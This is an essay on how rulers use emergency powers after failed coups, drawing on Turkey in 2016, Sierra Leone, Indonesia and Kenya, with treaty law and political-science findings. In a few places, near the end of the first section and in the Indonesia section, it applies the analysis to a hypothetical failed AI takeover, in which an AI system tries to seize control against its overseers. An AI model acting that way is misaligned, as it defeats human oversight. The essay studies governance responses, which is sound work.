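# Emergency powers and executive aggrandizement after failed coups, and what they suggest about a failed AI takeover

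## Failed coups, states of emergency and executive aggrandizement

Emergency powers are extra powers that a government may use for a limited time during a war, a revolt or another crisis. When soldiers or officials try to remove a ruler and fail, the ruler may declare an emergency to find the people responsible and prevent a second attempt. Turkey's government did this in July 2016, five days after a group of officers bombed the parliament and tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. In some countries the ruler later gives the powers back, but in others some of them become permanent law, and courts, parliaments and opposition parties end up weaker than before the attempt.

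### What counts as a failed coup

A coup attempt is an illegal, overt effort by people inside the state, usually soldiers, to remove the ruler. This definition follows *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne 2011), which compared fourteen earlier studies that differed on who can stage a coup and by what means. The paper excludes several kinds of event that others had counted. The target must be the chief executive. When Argentina's armed forces pressed President Frondizi's cabinet into resigning in 1959, Frondizi stayed in office, so the episode does not qualify. The plotters must belong to the state, which rules out popular uprisings and foreign invasions, such as the Tanzanian army's overthrow of Idi Amin in Uganda in 1979. They need not be soldiers. In 1962 Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, led an attempt that failed because he could not win enough support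 in the army.

Powell and Thyne also count only visible attempts to take power. They exclude plots and rumours, partly because the press often misses them and partly because a government can gain from inventing one as an excuse for emergency rule. By this definition, a failed coup is something people saw happen, although the ruler may still exaggerate how many took part.

Powell and Thyne count a coup attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The Soviet officials who removed Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991 held it for only three, so their attempt counts as a failure. Powell and Thyne concede that a week is somewhat arbitrary, but the alternative would be to ask whether the plotters got what they wanted, and coup leaders almost always profess to want democracy and freedom. When an attempt fails, the incumbent (the ruler or government in office when it began) stays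 in power.

About half of all coup attempts worldwide since 1946 did not unseat the incumbent, according to the Colpus dataset. Serving members of the security forces took part in more than 96 per cent of attempts. Nearly three-quarters of attempts take place in dictatorships, where there are fewer checks on the executive left to weaken, so conclusions about elected governments rest on far fewer cases.

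### The legal model of a state of emergency

A state of emergency is a declared legal condition in which the executive gets extra powers and may restrict some rights for a limited time. The details differ between countries. Turkey's constitution as it stood in 2016 is a useful example because the Venice Commission, a panel of constitutional experts that advises the Council of Europe, examined it in its *Opinion on Emergency Decree Laws Nos. 667-676 Adopted Following the Failed Coup* (2016). The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation to which almost every European state belongs.

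Under that constitution, the government could declare an emergency after an attempted coup only if there was widespread violence aimed at destroying the democratic order or fundamental rights, or if violence had seriously disrupted public order. It had to publish the decision and submit it at once to parliament, which had to meet even during a recess. Approval covered a limited period, and any extension needed a new vote. Such a time limit is a sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless it is renewed.

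The main power the government gained was to issue emergency decrees, which have the force of law without parliament's prior approval. In ordinary times, the Turkish cabinet could legislate by decree only on specified subjects and only after parliament had authorised it. During an emergency, parliament's approval came afterwards. The government had to send each decree to parliament on the day it was published, or the decree lapsed, and parliament's rules of procedure allowed at most thirty days for debate and decision. Emergency decrees could deal only with matters that the emergency made necessary. Because they took effect before parliament voted, the value of its review depended on how quickly it acted.

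The Venice Commission inferred a further limit from the constitution's commitment to democracy and the separation of powers. It argued that without any bounds on emergency powers, the constitution would contain "a mechanism of self-destruction". A government may use decrees to meet the danger, but unless the constitution expressly allows it, it may not use them to give itself new permanent powers or to permanently change the membership or working of the courts and other constitutional bodies.

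The Commission has since turned the same ideas into questions that can be asked about any country, in *The Updated Rule of Law Checklist* (2025). It asks whether parliament and the courts can review, throughout an emergency, whether the emergency exists, how long it lasts and whether each measure is necessary. It asks because governments may abuse emergency powers to stay in office and silence the opposition. The checklist is not binding, but the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe endorsed it in 2026 and urged states to assess themselves against it before they adopt emergency measures, and to publish the results.

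### Derogation from human rights treaties

A government that suspends rights may also be breaking its human rights treaties. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, and the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the members of the Council of Europe, both allow derogation, in which a state gives formal notice that it is suspending some of its treaty duties during an emergency.

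Derogation goes further than the restrictions governments may impose in normal times, such as limits on a demonstration to protect public order. In *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001), the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, took the view that these ordinary restrictions are generally enough even during a natural disaster or a mass demonstration with some violence. The two treaties set similar conditions for derogation.

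| | Covenant, Article 4 | European Convention, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | An officially proclaimed public emergency that threatens the life of the nation | War or another public emergency that threatens the life of the nation |
| Rights that no state may suspend | Life; freedom from torture and cruel treatment; freedom from slavery and servitude; no prison for failure to meet a contract; no retroactive criminal punishment; recognition as a person before the law; freedom of thought, conscience and religion | Life, except for deaths from lawful acts of war; freedom from torture and ill-treatment; freedom from slavery and servitude; no punishment without law |
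| Notice goes to | The other states in the treaty, through the UN Secretary-General | The Secretary General of the Council of Europe |
| Reviewing body | Human Rights Committee | European Court of Human Rights |

The Human Rights Committee treats the Covenant's list as a minimum. It holds that no emergency can justify hostage-taking, abduction or secret detention. Even in an emergency, only a court may convict a person of a crime, defendants must be presumed innocent, and detainees must be able to ask a court to rule without delay on whether their detention is lawful. The Committee reasons that a ban on torture protects few people if no judge can find out who is being held. These guarantees are directly relevant after a coup attempt, when the police may arrest thousands of people in a few days.

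A derogating state must report which provisions it has suspended and why, and must report again when it extends or ends the emergency. These notices let other governments check its conduct against its stated reasons. The Committee has complained that some states sent no notice, and that it learned of their emergencies only by chance, while examining their routine reports.

Judges usually defer to governments on whether a crisis threatens the life of the nation. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023) summarises the case law. The Court interprets the phrase as an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens the organised life of the community, and it accepted that the attempted coup in Turkey met this standard. Greek army colonels who seized power in 1967 also claimed an emergency and gave notice of derogation,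 but the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints alongside the Court, found no emergency that could justify it. The Court likewise rejected Armenia's claim that post-election demonstrations in Yerevan had threatened the life of the nation.

Even in a genuine emergency, both treaties allow only measures "strictly required by the exigencies of the situation". Lawyers divide this requirement into necessity, proportionality and temporariness.

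To decide whether a measure was necessary, the Court asks whether ordinary law would have been enough, whether the measure was a genuine response to the emergency, and whether officials used it for its intended purpose. For example, police would fail this test if they used a power to detain armed plotters against a journalist with no connection to the plot.

Proportionality limits an emergency measure's territory, subject matter and duration to what the danger calls for. The Human Rights Committee requires governments to justify each measure separately, so a valid declaration of emergency does not validate everything done under it.

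Temporariness is the weakest of these tests in European law. The Human Rights Committee calls for derogations to be temporary and makes the return to normal life their predominant objective. The European Court of Human Rights, by contrast, has never required the emergency itself to be temporary, and it accepted the one in Northern Ireland for many years. The Court's *Guide sur l'article 15 de la Convention européenne des droits de l'homme* (2025), the French edition of its guide, repeats the point. Instead, the Court tightens its scrutiny as the danger fades, so a measure it would have tolerated in the first week may be unlawful a year later.

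All of this supervision comes after the fact. The Court leaves national authorities a "wide margin of appreciation", or room for their own judgment, because they are closer to events, and it normally judges their choices by what they knew at the time. This is sensible when a government faces an emergency, but it means that the authority gaining the extra powers is the first to judge how much power it needs.

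### Executive aggrandizement

Rulers can also weaken the checks on their power without declaring an emergency. In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), the political scientist Nancy Bermeo gave the name executive aggrandizement to cases in which an elected ruler does this step by step, usually through legal means. The ruler puts each change to some kind of vote or decrees it lawfully, and so can present it as the will of the people.

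Ecuador is an example of executive aggrandizement. In 2007 President Rafael Correa asked voters to approve an assembly to write a new constitution, and 82 per cent agreed. He then persuaded the assembly to force congress into permanent recess and take over its legislative work. His party won 73 per cent of the seats in the 2013 elections, and in December 2015 the legislature voted to abolish presidential term limits.

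Turkey was Bermeo's other main example in an article published six months before the coup attempt. Constitutional changes in 2010 gave the president the power to name fourteen of the seventeen Constitutional Court judges. A 2014 law gave the justice minister more control over the body that supervises judges, and within six months more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts. Erdoğan had thus been weakening the courts for years before the coup attempt. Assessing what the failed coup changed requires separating its effect from this existing trend.

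A coup removes the ruler illegally and usually quickly, while in executive aggrandizement the ruler stays in office and gains power through slow, lawful steps. A self-coup falls between the two, with an elected ruler suspending the constitution outright, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Bermeo counted five self-coups in the 1990s, but only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger.

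Personalism is the degree to which one ruler, rather than a ruling group, controls appointments, the security forces and the party. Political scientists score it from 0 to 1 in dictatorships, using signs such as whether the ruler has a paramilitary guard loyal only to him and whether he alone picks the party's leadership. The score measures how a regime's insiders share power, whereas executive aggrandizement concerns the courts, parliaments and opponents who might stop the government from outside. Either can therefore occur without the other. A governing party could capture the courts while its leaders still made decisions together, and a dictator who already faced no independent courts could take power away from his fellow generals. Autocratization is a broader term for any substantial decline in how democratic a country is, whatever its starting point.

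Executive aggrandizement is hard to resist because its steps look ordinary. Established democracies often change their election laws, and few people will protest a new voter registration procedure. Bermeo adds that the rulers are often acting in self-defence. Correa's three elected predecessors had all lost office early, and she regards his policies as a predictable reaction to that history. A ruler who has just survived a coup attempt has a stronger motive of the same kind, and a state of emergency lets him act faster. Bermeo describes aggrandizement as slower than a coup, but her definition includes changes that a freely elected official lawfully decrees. An emergency decree that permanently removes a check on the ruler would fit that definition, even if it took only a few weeks.

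The danger that sets off this process can be real. The Venice Commission called the Turkish coup attempt an existential threat to the country's democracy and accepted that the state had to react swiftly, but it doubted that the emergency still existed when the government extended emergency rule three months later. The same problem could follow a failed AI takeover, in which an AI system tries to gain control against the will of its human overseers and someone detects and stops it. The people who stopped it would have good reason to ask for wide authority over AI models and the computers that run them, and others would have good reason to grant it. No such attempt has occurred, so any account of its aftermath is an inference from what governments have done after other failed seizures of power. It is unclear whether a society could give its defenders enough power to deal with the AI system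 and later take that power back.

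## Why defeating a coup attempt strengthens those who defeated it

Many rulers who survive a coup attempt soon hold more power than before, even though the whole country knows that some of their own officers tried to remove them. In *The Rush To Personalize* (2023), Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin explain why this happens in dictatorships by looking at the ruler's relations with the elites, meaning the officers, ministers and party leaders who helped him into office and could still push him out.

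### How a failed attempt frees a ruler

A dictator wants to depend less on the elites around him, and they want to keep their influence, so he gains power at their expense. No independent court will settle the dispute, but some of the elites command troops and could overthrow him. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, in *Personalism in Dictatorships*, describe the risk of such a coup as the main deterrent to a ruler who wants more power. The threat deters him because the important steps towards personal rule are hard to hide. Officers notice when the ruler promotes his relatives over them or sets up a guard loyal only to him, and they can react while they still have soldiers.

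Algeria in 1967 shows how rivals can restrain a leader and how a failed coup can remove that restraint. Houari Boumédiène had taken power two years earlier with the help of Colonel Tahar Zbiri, and they governed through a 26-member Council of the Revolution. As Zbiri's faction came to dominate the council, Boumédiène stopped convening it and made decisions in the cabinet, where he had a majority. Zbiri protested, and Boumédiène dismissed or reassigned five council members. Four days later Zbiri sent tanks towards Algiers, but loyal police and air force units stopped them. Within days Boumédiène controlled every senior appointment in the army and the ruling party. He then abolished the army's general staff and took command of the armed forces himself, without meeting armed resistance.

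Timoneda and colleagues explain the difference by separating the ruler's motive from his opportunity. A ruler who has survived a coup attempt has a clear motive to take more power. He knows that his arrangements for keeping his colleagues content have failed, and rulers who lose office by force tend to end up dead, in prison or in exile. But most dictators would like more power at any time, so motive alone cannot explain why they take it just after a failed coup.

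Defeating a coup attempt strengthens a ruler mainly by giving him information. A dictator who rewards loyalty and punishes dissent has trouble finding out who is loyal, because everyone around him has reason to claim to be. A coup attempt forces officers to choose sides in a few hours. Afterwards the ruler knows who joined the plotters, who fought them and who waited to see what happened. He can arrest the plotters, and interrogating them may produce more names. He is also on the alert, so he is harder to surprise again. He can also use the plot as a pretext to dismiss powerful people who had nothing to do with it.

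The elites who stayed loyal are also frightened, because a rival faction came close to taking over and they would probably have lost their posts under it. A smaller share of power under the present ruler looks better to them than none under someone else. So when the ruler proposes a new guard or a purge of the officer corps, he is protecting them too, although they lose some influence. Each purge shrinks the ruling group, and those who remain have more reason to fear exclusion from it.

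The threat of another coup also becomes less believable, because the elites have used their strongest weapon and it has failed. The ruler may not be strong, since plots often fail because of incompetence or bad luck, and Timoneda and colleagues accept that such a failure is little evidence of the balance of forces. They therefore consider the ruler's advantage temporary. To make it permanent, he has to take over appointments, put key institutions under his direct command and build new armed units before the advantage fades. They expect him to begin with the security forces, since nearly all plotters come from them. In their data, personalism rises by more than a third on average in the two years after a failed coup.

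The argument applies to threats from inside the regime. A ruler who escapes a lone assassin or faces a rebel army in the provinces has a motive to protect himself, but he learns much less about which colleagues would betray him than a ruler who defeats a coup.

### A worked illustration

Timoneda and colleagues make their case in words. A small example, with invented numbers, shows how it works. Suppose the ruler openly tries to take power from the elites. Let V be what they gain if they resist and win, including the posts they would otherwise lose. Let C be the cost to them if they resist and fail, and p their chance of success. They resist if

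p × V > (1 − p) × C

With V = 10 and C = 20, they resist when p is 0.7 and give way when it is 0.4. A failed coup may also change V and C. If the ruler executes the plotters, C goes up for anyone thinking of following their example. If the likely replacement is a hostile faction, V goes down.

| Situation | p | V | C | p × V | (1 − p) × C | The elites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the failed coup | 0.7 | 10 | 20 | 7 | 6 | resist |
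| The ruler has removed the plotters | 0.4 | 10 | 20 | 4 | 12 | give way |
| Failure now costs twice as much | 0.7 | 10 | 40 | 7 | 12 | give way |
| Winning is now worth half as much | 0.7 | 5 | 20 | 3.5 | 6 | give way |

The condition can be written as p > C / (V + C), so with the original values the elites resist only if their chance of success is above two-thirds. Their chance of 0.7 was only just above that. If it had dropped from 0.95 to 0.75, they would still have resisted, which suggests that a failed coup helps a ruler most when his colleagues could already barely restrain him.

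The example assumes that everyone agrees on p, but in practice people guess it, and wrong guesses are one reason officers attack rulers who turn out to be secure. Zbiri misjudged how much of the Algerian army would follow him.

### Sierra Leone, 1971

In 1967 the army commander arrested Siaka Stevens just after he had taken the oath as prime minister of Sierra Leone, and Stevens spent the following year in exile in Guinea. A mutiny in 1968 brought him back to office. He then began to recruit soldiers mainly from the northern peoples who supported him, and in 1969 he pensioned off officers from the Mende, the largest group in the south.

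In 1970 Stevens's party split when politicians from the Temne, the largest northern group, objected to his drive to become executive president and founded a new party. He declared a state of emergency, banned the new party and arrested its leaders. The emergency gave him extra powers and prohibited all political activity. It was already in force when the coup attempt came, and parliament renewed it after a year.

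The army commander in 1971 was Brigadier John Bangura, a Temne who had helped return Stevens to office but had since turned against him. On 23 March soldiers attacked Stevens's residence in Freetown, and NZPA-Reuter's *COUP BID FAILS* (1971) reported two of them dead. Bangura took over the revolt and announced on the radio that he was leading it. Stevens went into hiding, and two days later NZPA-Reuter's *Sierra Leone confusion* (1971) still described his whereabouts as a mystery. The army divided along ethnic lines. Then its third-in-command, Lieutenant Colonel Sam King, denounced the coup in a broadcast, and other senior officers arrested Bangura. Stevens survived because the army could not agree, and he showed very little strength of his own.

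Stevens still moved quickly. On 26 March he signed a defence pact with Guinea's president, Sékou Touré, and two days later the first of 200 to 300 Guinean soldiers arrived. Press' *Sierra Leone crisis GUINEAN TROOPS GUARD STEVENS* (1971) described the tight cordon they formed around his residence, while he warned of "dangerous elements" in his own army. He paid the loyal soldiers about 40,000 leones to accept the foreign troops and give up their own weapons. An army would be unlikely to agree to this in ordinary times.

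On 4 April Stevens proposed a new paramilitary force, arguing that the country could not afford a large army. In mid-April parliament passed a republican constitution. A previous prime minister had introduced a draft several years earlier that had no executive president. Stevens had the new constitution amended almost at once to create the office, with wide powers over political and military appointments. According to the University of Central Arkansas' *41. Sierra Leone (1961-present)*, a chronology of the country's conflicts, parliament elected him president on 21 April, 29 days after the attack on his house.

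Stevens chose Colonel Joseph Momoh to command the army. Momoh was a fellow Limba and had passed him intelligence during the coup attempt. He did not object to the rival force, partly out of loyalty and partly because he now knew that other senior officers supported Stevens. The government executed Bangura and three fellow plotters in June.

The force itself took longer to build. In the first month Stevens had only a plan for it and relied on the Guineans, fifty of whom stayed on as his personal guard. A year after the coup attempt it had perhaps 200 men, still in training, according to the CIA's then-secret *Sierra Leone Handbook* (1972). The CIA's analysts wrote that Stevens had "exploited the coup attempt to achieve long-sought political changes", but thought that his dependence on force made him vulnerable and that he was most likely to lose office through another coup. Instead, his party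 won 84 of the 97 seats in parliament in 1973, a referendum approved a one-party state in 1978, and he retired in 1985, handing the presidency to Momoh.

### Indonesia, 1965–66

Stevens was the target of the coup attempt and benefited from its defeat. In Indonesia, the general who suppressed the attempt benefited, and the president lost his office.

President Sukarno had kept his position by balancing the army against the Communist Party, which claimed about three million members. On the night of 30 September 1965, troops led by Lieutenant Colonel Untung, a battalion commander in the presidential guard, set out to seize the army's leaders and killed six generals, including the army's commander. They called themselves the 30 September Movement and announced on the radio that they were protecting Sukarno from a plot by his generals and that a revolutionary council would take over the government.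 Their claim to be defending the president makes it debatable whether this was a coup attempt in Powell and Thyne's sense. Historians still disagree about who planned it.

Major General Suharto commanded the army's strategic reserve, and the movement had not targeted him. On the morning of 1 October he took charge of the leaderless army. By evening his troops held the radio station and the main square in Jakarta, and the next day they took the air base that served as the movement's headquarters. Sukarno had spent part of 1 October at that base, which made it easy for his enemies to link him to the plot. He appointed another general as the army's caretaker, but Suharto refused to stand aside, and Sukarno then gave him the task of restoring order.

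On 10 October Suharto set up the Operational Command for the Restoration of Security and Order (Kopkamtib). It let the army arrest and interrogate suspects without going through the ordinary courts and investigate civil servants for communist sympathies. Within two weeks of the attempt, Sukarno also had to appoint Suharto commander of the army. The army blamed the Communist Party for the killing of the generals, and over the following months soldiers and civilian militias killed around half a million people, by most estimates, and detained many more. This destroyed the party, which Sukarno had used as a counterweight to the army.

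On 11 March 1966, with students demonstrating against the government, troops without insignia appeared around the palace during a cabinet meeting. Sukarno left by helicopter for Bogor, a town south of Jakarta. Three generals followed him and came back that evening with a signed order instructing Suharto to take all measures he considered necessary to guarantee security and the stability of the government. The next day Suharto used it to ban the Communist Party in the president's name, and a week later he arrested a group of Sukarno's ministers. Sukarno protested that he had not transferred his authority to anyone. In June the national assembly, by then without its communist members, confirmed the order, so he could no longer withdraw it. In March 1967 the assembly made Suharto acting president. He governed until 1998, and Kopkamtib lasted until 1988.

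Sukarno was still president the day after the attempt, but he did not command the troops who had ended it. Each time he signed an extension of Suharto's authority, refusing would have meant confronting the only organised force left in the capital. Timoneda and colleagues write about rulers who defeat their own plotters, but the same reasoning applies to a subordinate who defeats the plotters for the ruler, and it might apply to a company or agency that stopped an AI system from seizing control.

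### What differs in elected governments

The argument about elites applies only partly to an elected government. Courts, parliament, opposition parties and the next election are the main restraints on an elected president, and his colleagues seldom restrain him by threatening to overthrow him. A failed coup does not change a court's legal powers, so if the president gains from it, he must gain in some other way.

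One way a failed coup can strengthen a government is by increasing its public support. Many people who dislike a government will rally to it when soldiers try to replace it by force. On the night of the Turkish attempt in July 2016, civilians went out to confront the tanks, and all four parties in parliament condemned the plotters. A government can then present its next measures as a defence of democracy, and at first many of its critics will agree. But this support may also cover measures against people other than the plotters. President Erdoğan called the uprising "a gift from God" because it gave him a reason to cleanse the army, and within days the arrests had reached judges and members of the political opposition.

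A failed coup also creates a problem for the opposition, whose complaints may overlap with the plotters'. *Failed coups, democratization, and authoritarian entrenchment* (Powell, Smith and Chacha, 2019) describes an example from Kenya, then a one-party state, where junior members of the air force tried to overthrow President Daniel arap Moi in August 1982. On the radio, the plotters accused the government of corruption, nepotism and eroding civil liberties, as many of Moi's peaceful critics had. After the coup failed, anyone who repeated these accusations risked sounding like a supporter of it. Moi's government detained opposition politicians and cracked down on the press, lecturers and student leaders.

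After a failed coup, legislators, judges and civil servants may become reluctant to oppose the government. A legislator who votes against emergency powers has to explain why the government should not have every tool it asks for against people who have just attacked it. A judge who releases a suspect for lack of evidence has to consider whether the government will treat the decision as sympathy for the plot. When enough judges and civil servants become cautious for this reason, the checks on the president stop working, even though no law has changed.

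Public sympathy fades, unlike the effects of a purge, and an elected government has to face the voters again. So an elected president, like a dictator, has a reason to act quickly. There is less evidence for the claim about elected presidents, because Timoneda and colleagues studied only dictatorships.

### The case for sharing power

Thyne and Powell (2016), in *Coup d'état or Coup d'Autocracy?*, argue instead that a failed coup is a credible signal to a surviving dictator that he must reform to stay in office. Complaining carries little risk, but officers who risk execution must be seriously discontented, and the ruler has to expect that others feel the same way. He can change nothing and wait for the next attempt, or he can open up the political system and hope that this makes him legitimate. He may reform without having become a democrat, because he prefers the risk of losing an election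 to the risk of a second coup. Reform could also remove the grievances that led to the first coup, and it might bring economic growth and better relations with other countries. Thyne and Powell accept that most failed coups do not lead to democracy, but they estimate that a failed coup roughly doubles the chance of it over the next three years.

Timoneda and colleagues reply that sharing power addresses the elites' wish to overthrow the ruler but adds to their ability to do it. A parliament or party committee with real authority gives his rivals a place to meet, a following and an obvious candidate to replace him. They may promise not to try again, but he cannot hold them to it. A ruler who has just discovered that his colleagues might kill him is likely to prefer taking away their ability to stage another coup over addressing their reasons for one. This seems right for the first months,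 when the plotters are in prison and few people will object to a purge. It is less convincing where the attempt failed narrowly and crowds were already in the streets, because then the ruler may be weak. Dahl and Gleditsch (2023) treat popular mobilization as the deciding factor in whether reform or autocracy follows.

Powell has since changed his mind. He, Smith and Chacha re-examined the thirteen transitions to democracy that had followed failed coups in the earlier study. In six of them a successful coup had occurred in the same period, and in five more the ruler had lost office in some other way, such as assassination or mass protest. That leaves Madagascar and Zambia. In Madagascar the government had already scheduled elections, and the men who seized a radio station in 1992 were followers of a radical preacher, not members of the regime. Zambia is the best case for the original argument.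 After soldiers briefly announced the overthrow of President Kenneth Kaunda in June 1990, he allowed a multiparty election and lost it. But before the attempt he had promised a referendum on one-party rule, in response to protests in which nearly thirty people had died.

Powell and colleagues concluded that a failed coup usually pushes a country further in the direction it was already moving. The attempt shows the incumbent who his opponents are and gives him a reason to remove them, whatever he plans to do next. In Burkina Faso in 2015, the presidential guard arrested the leaders of a transitional government that was preparing elections. The coup failed within a week, parliament dissolved the regiment, and voters elected a president in November. In Kenya, Moi had made the country a one-party state by law two months before the coup attempt there. Afterwards he replaced the heads of the air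 force and the police, and his government took away parliament's right to obtain information from the president's office. He then moved against Charles Njonjo, a former ally with great influence over the security services, and used an early election in 1983 to remove many of Njonjo's supporters.

This challenges Timoneda and colleagues as well as Thyne and Powell, because a ruler who was already gathering power would have gained some of it without a coup attempt. Stevens had wanted an executive presidency since at least 1970, when his party split over it, but until the end of March 1971 the army could still stop him.

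## Rule by decree in Turkey after July 2016

Turkey is the best-documented case of emergency rule after a failed coup, because official bodies recorded how the government treated the country's detailed written limits on emergency rule. Erdoğan, like Stevens, was already gathering power when soldiers attacked, but he led an elected government in a country with an active opposition.

### From the attempt to the first decree

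On the evening of 15 July 2016, soldiers blocked the Bosphorus bridges in Istanbul with tanks, while other plotters attacked the presidential compound and the intelligence agency. They bombed parliament during an emergency session against the coup and made a newsreader on state television read out their declaration. Erdoğan left his hotel fifteen minutes before they raided it, according to *Observations of the Ministry of Justice of the Republic of Turkey* (2016). He asked the public by video call to take to the streets, and the attempt failed that night.

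The official death toll has since risen slightly. Nils Muižnieks, then the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner, paid tribute to 241 dead, 173 of them civilians, in his October 2016 *Memorandum on the Human Rights Implications of the Measures Taken*. The ministry counted 246 dead and 2,194 injured that same month. Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye to mark 10th anniversary of failed coup* gives the current figures as 253 dead and more than 2,700 injured.

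The government blamed the coup attempt on followers of Fethullah Gülen, an Islamic cleric living in the United States whose movement ran schools, charities and businesses. Gülen had once helped Erdoğan reduce the army's political influence, but they later fell out. In December 2013 investigators accused members of the government of corruption, and Erdoğan called the case a Gülenist conspiracy. Gülen, who died in 2024, denied any part in the coup attempt. The Venice Commission noted that a very large part of Turkish society shared the government's view, but the Commission is not a court and did not rule on who organised the attempt.

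On 20 July the cabinet, chaired by Erdoğan, declared a ninety-day state of emergency. Parliament interrupted its summer recess to approve it. The Commission dates the approval to the same day, while *The failed coup and Turkey's path towards autocracy* (Aydın, 2026) dates it to 21 July.

The government sent its notices of derogation on 21 July. The notice to the United Nations listed thirteen provisions of the Covenant, including those on liberty, fair trial, privacy and free expression, but did not describe the government's measures. The government told the Council of Europe about the measures but not which rights they affected, so neither organisation received a full account of which measure suspended which right. The Venice Commission left it to the treaty bodies to decide whether the notices were valid.

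The first emergency decree, Decree Law 667, took effect on 23 July, and the government issued nine more by the end of October. The government extended the state of emergency seven times before letting it end in July 2018. By then it had issued 32 decrees, 12 of which ordered mass dismissals, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s post-coup crackdown, 10 years on*. The center, an organisation of Turkish exiles, is critical of the government.

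### What the government did with Decree 667

The Venice Commission's *Emergency Decree Laws of July* (2016) contains the Turkish authorities' English translation of the decree. In the first article, the government stated two aims, to respond to the attempted coup and to fight terrorism. It then closed the institutions on five annexed lists, on the ground that they belonged to Gülen's network or had a connection or contact with it.

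| Type of institution | Number closed |
|---|---|
| Associations | 1,125 |
| Schools | 934 |
| Student dormitories | 109 |
| Foundations | 104 |
| Health institutions | 35 |
| Trade unions | 29 |
| Universities | 15 |
| Total | 2,351 |

The state took the closed institutions' property without compensation and barred all claims against the Treasury for their debts. Read literally, this meant that a supplier with an unpaid bill had lost the money, even if he had no connection to Gülen. Students of the closed universities moved elsewhere but had to keep paying their old fees. Ministers could also close institutions that were not on the lists.

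The government used the same loose test for its own employees. They were to lose their jobs if officials considered them to have a "relation, connection or contact" with a terrorist organisation or with a group that the National Security Council, a body of ministers and military commanders under the president, had identified as a threat. Those dismissed could never work for the state again or join a private security company. They lost their passports and had fifteen days to leave state housing.

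The decree also allowed the police to hold suspects in terrorism and some other cases for up to thirty days before bringing them to a judge. Prosecutors could have officers attend or record detainees' meetings with their lawyers. Courts could not suspend any measure under the decree while they heard a challenge to it, so a school that sued would stay closed until the case ended.

### How the government passed the legal limits

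The Venice Commission accepted that the government had good reasons to declare an emergency and had followed the formal procedure, but it objected to what the government did afterwards.

When it declared the emergency, the government did not say what danger it was responding to or what it intended to do about it. In 1991 the Turkish Constitutional Court had limited emergency decrees to the reasons and goals behind the emergency, but nobody can test a decree against reasons the government has not stated. Parliament also set no terms when it approved the declaration. In later notes to the Council of Europe on individual decrees, the government presented the emergency mainly as a way to defeat Gülen's network.

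The decrees nevertheless reached people with no link to Gülen or the coup attempt, including people dismissed for alleged links to the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group that had fought the Turkish state for decades. The Venice Commission agreed that the state had to fight the PKK, and it accepted that emergencies can change, as when an epidemic follows a natural disaster. But parliament had granted the powers for a specific crisis, and the Commission thought the government should deal with other threats through ordinary law. It left individual cases to the Turkish courts.

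Later decrees had even less to do with the coup attempt. The government dismissed academics who had signed a peace petition, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom. KESK, a confederation of Turkish public-sector unions, says the government also used its emergency powers to make winter tyres compulsory. In March 2018 the UN human rights office concluded that several decrees were unrelated to any national threat, and inferred that the government was using its powers to stifle criticism. Ankara called these findings "biased" and "unacceptable", according to *UN calls for Turkey to end state of emergency, curb violations*.

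The constitution requires a separate law to set out what the government may do in an emergency. That law, which dates from 1983, contains a closed list of measures that does not include dismissing public servants. It allows the government to suspend an association's activities for up to three months after considering its case, but not to dissolve it. The Turkish authorities argued that their decrees had the same legal force as the 1983 law and so did not have to follow it strictly. The Venice Commission objected that this would make the constitutional requirement pointless, because a government could rewrite the limits on its powers whenever it used them.

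The Commission also considered a reading more favourable to the government, in which the list binds only regional governors. On that reading, no law defined the cabinet's powers, and the government had acted "in a legal vacuum". Either way, the government had not met the constitution's condition, although the Commission left the final ruling to the Constitutional Court.

Parliament had thirty days to decide on each decree, but it was in recess until 1 October. The Turkish authorities said that the government had submitted its decrees promptly, and argued that the thirty days ran only from the members' return. The speaker or the president could have recalled parliament, which had already met during the recess to approve the emergency, and the Venice Commission did not know why neither did. Parliament approved Decree 667 on 18 October, 88 days after the cabinet adopted it. It approved four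 others only between 8 and 10 November, which was late even by the government's reading of the limit. By 1 September the government had already issued the lists naming most of the people dismissed in 2016.

On 13 October 2016 the Constitutional Court rejected the main opposition party's challenge to Decree 667. The constitution bars challenges to emergency decrees, but in 1991 the court had been willing to examine those that went beyond the emergency's period or territory. The court abandoned this approach in the 2016 ruling. It could review a decree only after parliament had approved it, as an ordinary law. The Commission wrote that the government ruled for more than two months without any checks "but its own good will".

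Emergency decrees normally set general rules that officials then apply to individuals, but the Turkish government also attached lists of names to its decrees. With Decree 668, adopted ten days after the coup attempt, it dismissed a long list of soldiers and closed listed newspapers and broadcasters. In August and September it dismissed civil servants in the same way. Because the government acted so quickly, the Venice Commission concluded that nobody could have examined the cases thoroughly.

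The lists also affected access to the courts, because the government argued that they were legislative acts, which individuals could not challenge. On that view, a teacher dismissed by her ministry could sue, but a colleague dismissed by list could not. The Commission found no reason why officials had dismissed some people one way and some the other. Turkish courts had not settled whether people on the lists could sue by the end of 2016. In November, the European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint from a listed teacher because he had not tried the Turkish courts first.

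Officials told the Commission's delegation that they judged people on a combination of signs, but they never officially published the criteria. The signs included making payments to the Gülen-linked Asya bank, belonging to certain trade unions, using the encrypted messaging app ByLock, sending children to Gülen's schools and subscribing to his movement's periodicals. Many thousands of people must have had such links innocently, because the state had worked with Gülen's organisations for years. The authorities said that the movement's criminal nature should have been obvious from December 2013, but the National Security Council did not clearly describe "parallel structures" as a threat until October 2014. The Commission asked the government to settle on a date. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that criminal convictions based on ByLock and similar links had violated the right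 to a fair trial and the ban on retroactive punishment.

The government also freed officials from legal, financial and criminal liability for what they did under the decrees. It said that officers needed reassurance when they departed from ordinary rules, such as the deadline for bringing a detainee to a judge, and that they remained liable for personal crimes. The Venice Commission replied that an officer could read the clause as permission to commit crimes, including the ill-treatment of detainees, and urged the government to repeal it. Other provisions increased that risk by letting prosecutors keep a detainee from seeing a lawyer for five days and by replacing officers' names with registration numbers in prison records. The Commission was very concerned by reports of torture after the coup attempt, but it had no power to investigate them.

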